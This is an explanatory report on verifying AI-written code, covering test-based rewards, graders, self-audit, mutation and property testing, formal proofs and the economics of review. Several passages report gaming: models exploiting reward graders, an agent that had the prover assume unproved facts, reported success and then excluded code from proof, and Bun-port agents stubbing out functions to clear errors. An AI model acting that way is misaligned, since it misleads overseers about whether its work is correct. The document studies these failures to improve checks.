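On one account, models should improve fastest where a computer can easily check the result, and training results mostly agree. *SWE-Universe* reports that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42%. Chen and colleagues' smaller model improved from 44.4% to 51.8% on LiveCodeBench after training on code. Tests also measured both improvements, so these figures would include false passes. Progress is also easier to notice where results are easy to test, which makes comparisons with other fields unreliable.

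However, how long a check takes only roughly predicts progress, because a skill can improve through training on a related one that is faster to check. Chen and colleagues needed about four seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and more than nine minutes to check 1,024 programs. Yet training on mathematics alone had already raised the same model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.6% to 44.4%, nearly as much as later training on code did.

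If this account is right, pass rates should improve faster than the software qualities that tests don't measure. Security followed this pattern for a time. On SusVibes, functional scores rose by half between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 while security got worse, and Veracode's average security pass rate hardly moved. But from April to September 2026, the share of working solutions in the best SusVibes results rose by only about two percentage points, while the share that were also secure rose by about 13. Functional scores had little room left to rise, and developers may have started to train for security.

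The evidence on maintainability is less clear. METR could not establish whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was growing. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra's code was half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but had more of its complexity in large functions. Visible tests can also be a misleading measure of progress. In SpecBench, weaker and stronger models passed nearly the same share of visible tests but differed on the held-out ones.

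### Rewards for quality

Developers don't have to train on test results alone. They can collect people's preferences between two answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They can also ask a model to grade code against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Either method could give the delivery-charge table a higher reward than the repeated charges, even though both pass the same tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists several systems of this kind for coding agents. One scores patches without running tests, using rubrics based on the project's code, and another combines test results with a learned grader.

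In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), DeepSeek argued that many problems had too few tests for a pass or fail to be reliable. It trained a reward model on test results and found that this model's scores were clearly better for training than the test results themselves. But in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), it used no reward models for mathematics, code or logic, because it had found that they led to reward hacking in large-scale training.

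DeepSeek-R1's final training stage included a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety. DeepSeek applied these to general requests and still used tests to reward code. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

More recent studies report similar difficulties. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models learned to exploit six of eight artificial biases in AI graders, after between 68 and 478 training steps. Graders can still be useful. In another study, a grader that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, but the models trained with it performed better. Most of this research concerns medicine, writing or general questions, so it provides little evidence on whether graders make code easier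 to maintain.

The improvements in finished models are consistent with training that rewards quality. The maintainers in METR's study preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's code to Claude Opus 4's mainly because it was better written, a difference that a test of output would not have rewarded. However, developers of leading models often leave training details out of their reports, as Chen and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't tell whether graders, better training examples or something else produced the improvement.

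A grader can also have a flaw that a model can exploit on every task, like the checker that accepted "python". For example, a grader based on SlopCodeBench's erosion score would reward a model for splitting large functions into small pieces, whether or not this made the code easier to change.

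## Stronger automatic checks, what they catch and what they cost

The easiest extra check on a passing patch is to ask the agent that wrote it to look at it again.

### Self-audit and review by another model

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a patch, the agent could audit it up to three times by reading the project, running tests and revising the code. It received no results from the benchmark's own tests.

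| Method | Issues resolved | Agent steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| One patch with self-audits | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Search that runs each test with and without the patch | 52.8% | 132,697 |

Self-audit took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt. It also resolved five fewer issues, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. An agent that misread an issue when writing the code will probably misread it again during the audit.

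The method in the last row also relies on agent-written tests, but it checks them. The agent writes a test meant to reproduce the reported bug, and the system runs it with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the patch gets no credit and the search moves to another part of the code. A patch gets extra credit if the project's existing tests still pass and the new test runs the changed lines. The search tries up to eight combinations of location and approach, and stops when a patch scores high enough.

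Mohsin and colleagues then removed parts of this method to see which mattered. Without the comparison between patched and unpatched code, the share of issues resolved fell to 47.4%, about the same as for eight attempts. Removing early stopping didn't change the share, but it raised the number of steps per resolved issue from 503 to 728. The comparison, which takes one extra test run, therefore accounted for most of the improvement. It can't catch a misreading that the test and the patch share. An issue counted as resolved if its patch passed the benchmark's tests, so all these figures may include some false passes.

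A second model can also review the patch. Guo and colleagues built a review process that kept a generated test only if it failed on the unpatched code. When the patched code still failed the test, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when it passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. A failure was more reliable evidence than a pass, partly because 89 of the 121 patches were defective to begin with. Automatic checks settled only 36 of the patches, and a small model judged the rest. The whole process caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the results of the official tests, it correctly judged all 122 patches in a nearly identical set, so the main difficulty was getting good evidence to the reviewer.

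### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. One tool can trace a customer's text from the web form to the database and warn that the first `find_orders` function is open to SQL injection. Another can report duplicated code, such as the two copies of the delivery charges. These tools usually take seconds or minutes. They need no expected results, so they can find some faults that functional tests don't reveal.

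They also raise false alarms. This function lets a user choose the column by which to sort orders:

```python
def sorted_orders(db, column):
    if column not in ("id", "item"):
        raise ValueError("unknown column")
    return db.execute("SELECT id, item FROM orders ORDER BY " + column).fetchall()
```

The function is safe because it accepts only two column names. A tool that warns about every query built by joining text will flag it anyway, and someone has to read the code to dismiss the warning. In the study by Bai and colleagues, about a third of the patches that pattern checks flagged were false alarms.

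A tool can reduce this work by reporting only problems that the patch introduced. Guo and colleagues did this after their static check rejected two correct patches because of errors already in the project. But ignoring old warnings also leaves any real faults they identify unfixed.

Static analysis is worst at finding what is missing from code. When Guo and colleagues gave AI reviewers automatically produced evidence about a patch's structure, the reviewers caught missing imports, but only 27% of cases where part of the program's logic was missing. General rules about code don't include requirements specific to one program, such as a shop's requirement that a manager approve refunds over 500 euros.

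### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the standard terms. A faulty copy is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if their results differ from those on the original program, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill.

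The shop's original refund function had two tests, one for an ordinary refund and one for a refund larger than the customer could claim. Between them they run every line, so line coverage is 100%. Here are six mutants of its code:

| Change | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| `amount <= 0` becomes `amount < 0` | no |
| `amount <= 0 or` disappears | no |
| `> paid` becomes `>= paid` | no |
| `or` becomes `and` | yes |
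| `refunded + amount` becomes `refunded - amount` | yes |
| `"sent"` becomes `"rejected"` | yes |

The mutation score is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The three surviving mutants also show which tests to add. Testing that the shop rejects a 0-euro refund would kill the first two, and testing that it sends a full 80-euro refund on an 80-euro order would kill the third.

With those two tests, the suite scores 100%, but the function still sends a 900-euro refund without approval. A mutation tool can change only code that exists, so it can't reveal that a rule is missing.

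Testing every mutant can take a lot of machine time. If a suite takes one minute and the tool makes 1,000 mutants, a full run takes about 17 hours of machine time, although several machines can share the work and the run for each mutant can stop at the first failure. Someone also has to examine the surviving mutants, because some changes don't affect the program's behavior. In the calendar function, changing `month < 1` to `month <= 0` has no effect on whole-number months, so no test can kill that mutant.

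Two earlier studies, mostly of tests written by people, found that high coverage and mutation scores were much weaker evidence that tests find real bugs once researchers compared suites of equal size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the comparison with 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods. Each method had a version with a real bug and a corrected version.

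When the models wrote tests from the corrected version, coverage and mutation scores both helped show which models' tests would catch the bug. When the models wrote tests from the buggy version, coverage was unreliable. Mutation scores didn't apply, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that program. A maintainer with a new patch from an agent is in the second situation, since the code may already be wrong. Mutation testing is therefore more useful for protecting working code against later changes than for deciding whether new code works.

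Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to write tests that catch planted faults, called mutants. Its tests rejected 91% of mutants of familiar kinds, but only 74% of the wrong patches that other systems had produced while trying to fix bugs. The tests accepted 78% of correct patches. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 8.7 (0.78/0.09) if the incorrect patches are like the mutants, but only 3.0 (0.78/0.26) if they are like the real mistakes.

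The mutants were still useful in training. The model resolved 43.0% of the issues it hadn't trained on, compared with 38.1% when the researchers left the mutants out. A team can also plant the kinds of fault that worry it most. Sion and April describe ACH, a system at Meta that creates faults of a chosen kind and then generates tests to catch them.

### General rules and trusted versions

In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs, instead of an expected result for each one, and a tool generates inputs to test it. Here are two rules for the calendar function, written for the Python library Hypothesis:

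```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(1, 9999), st.integers(1, 12))
def test_calendar_repeats(year, month):
    assert days_in_month(year, month) == days_in_month(year + 400, month)

@given(st.integers(1, 9999))
def test_400_years(start):
    total = sum(days_in_month(year, month)
                for year in range(start, start + 400)
                for month in range(1, 13))
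    assert total == 146097
```

Both rules are true of the Gregorian calendar. The faulty function satisfies the first rule for every year and month, so that test will pass however many inputs are generated. The test of the second rule fails on its first input, because the function counts 146,100 days in every 400-year period, three too many.

The programmer needs to think of a rule that the faulty program breaks, but not of the year 2100 as a case to test. According to *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), programmers use this method less than ordinary tests because meaningful rules are hard to find. The paper describes an agent that proposes the rules itself. The agent found real bugs in several widely used Python libraries, including one in the numerical library NumPy that the maintainers acknowledged. People still had to read its reports to decide which bugs were genuine.

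If a trusted version of the program already exists, nobody has to invent a rule. Differential testing gives both versions the same inputs and compares the results. Python's standard library includes a correct calendar:

```python
import calendar

def test_against_library():
    for year in range(2001, 2401):
        for month in range(1, 13):
            expected = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
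            assert days_in_month(year, month) == expected
```

Comparing all 4,800 months in the 400-year cycle is certain to find the century-year bug. Only three of those months are wrong, so comparing 1,000 months chosen at random would find it only about 47% of the time.

Differential testing is most useful when a team translates a program into another language or makes it faster, because the old version supplies the expected results. EvalPlus and UTBoost also relied on trusted solutions. But a new feature usually has no earlier version to compare against. Two versions can also behave differently and both be acceptable, so somebody has to decide whether a difference is an error.

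### Tests written after seeing the patch

TestJack is an automatic auditing system that uses the request to make that decision. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, applied it to benchmark tasks for which a reference solution already existed. It works as follows:

1. An agent divides the request into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests check.
2. It reads the patch, looking for missing cases, branches that no test runs, and stored answers.
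3. For each suspected fault, it writes a test. The test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.
4. A second agent compares the test with the request and rejects it if it demands something that the request does not.

TestJack counts a patch as wrong if at least one test remains after this process. The last step matters because a reference solution contains many incidental choices. PatchDiff leaves this judgment to people. Yao and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined and could not decide on most of them.

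The researchers audited 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. The patches came from models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Share that TestJack judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% |
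| **Total** | **4,487** | **34.4%** |

Of the 1,545 rejected patches, 1,240 came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long, newly written tasks. Its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. The low figure for SWE-bench Verified suggests that false passes are much less common on smaller fixes, though different models attempted the two benchmarks.

One of the rejected patches was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to find the image files for each album and store their locations in the database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the images but didn't create the database column needed to store their locations. The benchmark's only test checked that the program had found a file called `cover.jpg`, so the patch passed. TestJack's test created a temporary database and looked for the column. Navidrome's own database tests would also have failed,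 but the benchmark didn't run them.

A reference solution can't settle what an ambiguous request means. In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring program had to report that a website had recovered after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution reset its counter before sending the report, so it reported a count of 0, while all seven patches reported 2. The request allowed either answer, and TestJack classed the problem as a fault in the request, as it does whenever a requirement is only implied and more than half of the models miss it. Under that rule, the models aren't faulted if most of them overlook something a careful programmer would have included. On the other hand, an AI model decides whether each test is fair, and any mistakes it makes could raise the figure.

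Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version on three of the benchmarks. It writes tests for requirements that the existing suite doesn't check, then audits up to three randomly chosen patches per task in detail and runs any successful tests from those audits on all the other patches for that task. One DeepSWE task was to add a new way to store website cookies, and 42 patches had passed its existing tests. Of these, 11 failed the tests written before the audits, and another 13 failed four tests that came from the three audits.

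This version cost $4,037, or about $1.40 per patch, compared with roughly $9 for a full audit. It found 72.4% of the wrong patches that the full audit found. But only about half of its rejections matched the full audit's, mainly because it applied one reading of an ambiguous request to every patch. Anyone using it would have to check which rejections were correct. SWE-ABS, which strengthens tests before seeing any patches, found only 9.9% of the wrong patches, so reading the patches made a large difference.

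TestJack can't be used the same way in ordinary development, because a maintainer reviewing a new feature has no reference solution. A model can still write tests from the request, but there is no reference solution to confirm that the expected results are right. Showing the new tests to the agent would help it correct the patch, but would make them visible tests.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover every input. A programmer states in logic what the program must do, and a tool called a prover tries to prove that the code always does it. A prover could show that `days_in_month` returns a number from 28 to 31 for every year and every valid month. The century-year bug would remain, because 29 is within that range. If the programmer wrote in the specification that every fourth year is a leap year, the prover could show that the faulty function meets it exactly.

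A proof shows that the program meets the written specification (P ⊨ S in the formula from Sion and April's paper), but not that the specification describes what the requester needs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that traditional verification offers little help in judging the specification.

A specification can look complete and still allow a useless program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. One part of the specification requires the result to be in order. The other can be put into words like this:

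> A number is in the result exactly when it is in the original list and appears once in the result.

A language model submitted a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The rule required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number appears once in the result. An empty list meets both requirements because it contains no numbers. An ordinary test based on the example at the end of the task description, which shows the sorted list that the program should return, would have caught the error.

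Models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to produce pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs in which both numbers were even, so it would accept 3 and 6. For a different problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that rejected correct solutions, the equivalent of a false fail.

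Mutants can also help find weak specifications. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a score based on how many mutants, or faulty copies of a program, fail verification. For a function that swaps capital and small letters, an exact specification scored 0.94 and a weak one written by a language model scored 0.36. A specification that required nothing scored 0.09, and only because the prover failed to complete an unrelated check on one mutant. The score can show that a specification is weak, but not which part to correct.

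These mistakes are common, at least among smaller models. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model that translated Python into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. In 60 of those failures (52.2%), the specification was too weak, and the prover often accepted the program anyway.

Faulty code can mislead models writing specifications, as it misled agents writing tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a faulty program. The faulty program usually did not pass verification. When it did, it was mostly because the model had copied the program's behaviour into the specification. Models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

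### Proved security software with faults

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project, in which AI agents wrote most of a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The prover established all 49,280 of the facts it had to prove about the code. For most components, these facts showed only that the code was free of errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, but for some they also showed that it computed the right result.

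The software still contained serious faults. In SSH, a protocol for connecting securely to another computer, both sides must combine several values in a fixed order to create an encryption key. The agent swapped two of the values. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The specification didn't mention the order, so the prover could not detect the mistake. In another component, an encoding routine worked only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. Tests with published answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

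The agent also tried to get around the prover. When it couldn't complete some of the proofs, it added a command that made the prover assume the missing facts were true, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and prohibited this, but the agent later excluded many sections of code from proof. He couldn't ban exclusions automatically because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs them, so a person has to check what the prover examined.

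A proof that the code returns the right result would not rule out a timing leak like the one in the agent's version of Django's login check, so Philipp tested timing separately. The agent also copied the same logic into several versions of one component instead of sharing it, a duplication similar to that of the delivery charges.

With agents, proofs take much less human time. Three components together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a similar one. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case. A full run of the prover takes hours. Most of the remaining human work is comparing the specification with the published standard.

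### Who pays for the check

With most of these methods, deciding what a check should require costs much more than running it. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour spends eight hours writing and reviewing a set of tests. That adds $800 to the cost of checking a single patch, or $2 per patch if the same tests check 400.

Benchmarks and training benefit most from this, because many attempts at the same task share one set of tests. TestJack's cheaper version saved money in the same way. Ordinary projects benefit when a test protects existing behaviour, since it runs on every later patch. But a new feature needs new expected results, and its tests run on only a few patches before the feature is accepted.

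With each change, someone also has to dismiss false alarms, examine surviving mutants and settle disputes about ambiguous requests. AI models can do some of this work, but then someone has to check for their mistakes too. Stronger checks therefore keep the effort of verification low mainly for behaviour that somebody has already described correctly and that many patches could break.

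## What weak tests do to the case for delegating

A maintainer who receives a passing patch from an agent can merge it without review, have someone review it, or discard it and write the change by hand. Running the tests takes almost no effort in any of these cases. The options differ in how much effort the maintainer puts into finding out whether the work is acceptable, and in how often an unacceptable patch gets through.

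### The price of a late defect

Let q be the share of passing work that is acceptable, and D the average cost of a defect that someone finds late, after the change is in use. Let c be the cost of the agent and the tests. If the maintainer merges every passing patch, the average cost of a patch is

c + (1 − q)D

Running the tests may cost a few cents, which is included in c. A faster test suite does not reduce (1 − q)D, the cost of not knowing which patches are wrong.

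The figures in this example are invented. Running the agent and the tests costs $10 per patch, and half of the passing patches are acceptable. A review costs $60 and misses 10% of the defective patches. Each defective patch it catches costs $120 to rework. Writing the change by hand costs $200 and leaves a defect 5% of the time.

Of 100 passing patches, 50 are defective, and the reviewer catches 45 of those and misses 5. Delegating with a review therefore costs 10 + 60 + 0.45 × 120 + 0.05D, or 124 + 0.05D, per patch, compared with 200 + 0.05D for working by hand.

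| Cost of a late defect | Tests alone | Agent and review | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $35 | $126.50 | $202.50 |
| $2,000 | $1,010 | $224 | $300 |

When a late defect costs only $50, relying on tests alone is cheapest even though half the merged patches are defective. It stops being cheapest at about D = $253. If r is the cost of a review, w the cost of rework and m the share of defects that the review misses, reviewing is worth the money when

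D > w + r / ((1 − q)(1 − m))

Better tests raise q, and with it the stakes at which a review starts to pay:

| q, the share of passing work that is acceptable | Review pays when D exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | $253 |
| 0.80 | $453 |
| 0.90 | $787 |
| 0.99 | $6,787 |

In this example, the case for delegating holds even with weak tests. Using the agent with a review costs $76 less than working by hand, whatever D is, because both leave a defect 5% of the time. This result depends on a good reviewer. If the reviewer missed 40% of defective patches, working by hand would be cheaper for any D above about $627.

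The share of passing AI patches that maintainers accepted in METR's study isn't a reliable source for q. Those maintainers also rejected human patches that their own projects had merged, and a maintainer who rejects a patch for clumsy style isn't predicting a $2,000 failure. If q counts every fault that a maintainer might object to, D has to be the average cost of all those faults, many of which cost little. The figure also comes from older models that had no chance to revise their patches.

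A team can estimate its own q by reviewing a sample of passing patches. Twenty reviews at $60 each cost $1,200. If ten of the patches are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 27% to 73%. If D is $2,000, that is enough to justify reviewing patches, because a review is worth its cost at every value in that range. If D is $300, the team needs a larger sample, because the break-even value of q is 63%, which falls inside the range.

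D is hard to estimate too, because a few defects can account for most of the cost. Suppose 99 defects in 100 cost $50 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $1,050, well above the level at which a review pays for itself. But a team that looked back over its last thirty defects would probably see only $50 ones and conclude that the tests were enough. Security flaws are an obvious example of these rare, expensive defects, and functional tests are especially poor at finding them.

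### What the verification-cost account already concedes

Proponents of the verification-cost account accept part of this. Wei requires a check to track quality closely. Catalini and colleagues count passing a unit test as part of doing the work, and leave people to verify what measurements don't capture, such as whether the shop wanted a manager to approve a 900-euro refund.

Their model gives this remainder a lot of weight. The amount of measurable work that gets done is

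L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

where T_m is the human time spent on such work, L_a is what the agents produce, and s_v is the share of it that people can verify. If agents do the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work and people can verify 40% of it, only 400 of those hours count. The other 600 use up resources and add hidden risk, because some of that output "satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". Counting all unverified work as worthless is harsher than the cost formula above, in which half of the unreviewed patches are fine.

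Catalini and colleagues also explain that a firm might skip a worthwhile review because it keeps the savings while other people bear some of the losses. Suppose a late defect costs $2,000, of which the firm pays $200 and customers bear the rest. With the invented figures above, relying on tests alone costs the firm $110 per patch and a review costs it $134, so it skips the review. Counting everyone's losses, relying on tests alone costs $1,010 per patch and a review costs $224. The paper therefore recommends liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their agents cause.

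Having another AI system review the work can save money, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. This happens, for example, when an agent misreads a request and then writes tests based on the same misreading. The warning is probably too broad for software. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy of the same model caught more of the planted faults than the builder's own tests did, so a review by the same model can still be useful.

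A person who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred, even if each judgment is easy. People also learn to judge work by doing routine work, which agents take over first. If fewer programmers get that practice, good reviewers will become scarcer as the number of patches grows. In the cost formula, r or m would rise over the years.

According to the paper, people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. The calendar function can also be checked that quickly, but a payment system with some unwritten rules cannot, even if its tests run just as fast.

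### When a worker stops checking

The person who decides whether to check an agent's work is often an employee, whose incentives differ from the employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision. In the model, a worker chooses what share of the work to give to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

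With the paper's default values, which are only illustrative, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. Delegating a task without checking the AI's work lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which lowers the worker's average gain by 1.4. So a worker who is poor at finding errors does the task by hand if that takes less than 1.4 in effort, and otherwise delegates it unchecked.

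Near that point, a small change in the effort of doing the task has a large effect. If it rises from 1.35 to 1.45, the worker switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. Nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken, and the worker ends up slightly better off than if they had carried on by hand. But the employer, for whom a failure matters more, loses about 2.2 on each task, nearly a third of what the work was worth to it.

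In the basic model, the abrupt change is between working by hand and delegating. Among workers who already delegate, checking grows gradually from nothing as they get better at finding errors. It becomes abrupt if the first bit of checking takes a lot of work or finds little, and Huang and colleagues try both variations. With one of their cost functions, the default values, and a task that takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, someone who could catch 35% of the AI's errors by trying as hard as possible doesn't check at all, while someone who could catch 36% makes the maximum effort. Code review may well follow this pattern, because a reviewer has to understand the surrounding program before finding anything.

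Weak tests could make unchecked delegation more common by making the AI look better than it is. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. The overestimate halves the apparent downside of delegating unchecked, from 1.4 to 0.7, so the worker does it for tasks that take half as much effort. A series of passing tests could easily produce an overestimate that large.

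Better AI can also leave some employers worse off, because it tempts workers who are poor at checking to stop doing the work themselves. Paying workers for observable checking has the opposite effect. In software, that would mean rewarding reviews as well as merged patches, though counting reviews may encourage quick approvals.

This is a theory about one worker and one task, and the researchers present no test of it, though they show how to fit it to data from radiology. Working alone, one clinician reading 38 cases matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of them. With the AI's help, the clinician matched the experts in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time per case. The model predicts this kind of loss in accuracy alongside a gain in speed, but the difference in accuracy is two cases for one person.

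### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence that delegation can work at scale. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

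| | Earlier level | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. Comparing each developer before and after adoption, and allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 46%. The effect was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

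Quality did not collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If half of the merged patches had contained serious and obvious defects, as in the invented example, one or both of these measures would probably have risen.

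He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects that nobody reverts, failures in service, and code that is hard to maintain. For example, if someone finds a customer's invoice one euro too low and corrects the delivery charge in a new pull request months later, neither measure would count the defect. Developers may also have used AI for the safer changes. The company had many new repositories and no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for other firms.

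The company's spending gives a rough idea of c. In April 2026 it spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main coding tool, or about $19 per pull request, not counting the developers' own time.

Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size. The company coped mostly by having AI review changes and by approving some changes automatically.

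Automatic approval takes little effort, but nobody knows how many defects it misses. The revert rate may have stayed flat because the human reviews the company gave up had been catching few defects, because AI reviewers caught the same defects, or because the defects AI reviewers missed had not yet caused trouble. Having people review a random sample of the automatically approved changes would help distinguish these explanations.

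People also check AI work less in some other settings, though for different reasons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a human review, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

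*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI. But at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments than similar ones. These figures measure how much people check, so a lower review rate does not by itself show that more defects got through.

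### Where a test suite is enough

It is reasonable to accept work on tests alone when D is small. A bug in a script that renames holiday photographs does little harm if the owner has a backup. The same goes for a prototype that someone will throw away next week, or a chart whose reader can see at a glance whether it looks right.

A team can also make D smaller by releasing a change gradually. Suppose a defect costs $2,000 if it reaches every user, but the team releases the change to 5% of them first. If that reveals 95% of defects at a cost of $100 each, the average cost falls to $195, and tests alone are again the cheapest option in the invented example. This works only for defects that people notice quickly and can undo. A gradual release would not have revealed the calendar function's error in time, and a company can't take back customer data that an attacker has copied.

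High-stakes work is easier to delegate when a mature test suite already describes what the software must do. The clearest case is translating a program into another programming language, because the old program's tests can check the new one. But the suite's mistakes then become part of the specification. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which had agents rebuild existing applications, one generated test typed into a web page before the page was ready and lost the text. No user had behaved that way, but an agent that treats the test as a requirement will write code to satisfy it.

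The port of Bun is the largest well-documented example of such a translation. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the language Zig. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes, which the Rust language either rejects or prevents automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it and made the model he used, so he is not a neutral source.

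The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust.
2. An agent translated each file, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents ran the existing tests and corrected the code until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

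In the third step, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. He also read much of the new code beside the old, and checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, points out that the rewrite took more than typing a prompt.

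The suite was unusually thorough. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million assertions. That is roughly one test for every nine lines of the Zig code, more than ten times as dense as SpecBench's visible suites. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions.

At list prices, the model cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, though he adds that the team would never have spent that time on it.

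By 8 July, less than eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion that also did some necessary work. Python has the same trap:

```python
assert graph.add(page) == 0
```

This assertion adds a page to a graph and checks the result. With its optimisation option on, Python skips every assertion, so the page is never added. In Bun, the Rust version of such a line ran in the debug builds that developers use but not in the release builds that users get, so some web pages stopped updating properly while developers edited them. A test of the debug build would have passed.

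Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set the size of a memory block to 64 and left a comment saying the proper value would come later. The old value was 2,048 in some cases. The change cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. No test had used that many names, but a person who read the comment could have found the problem in seconds.

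The team has fixed all 19. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, partly through work done after the port. In one test, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, and the new one was using 0.6.

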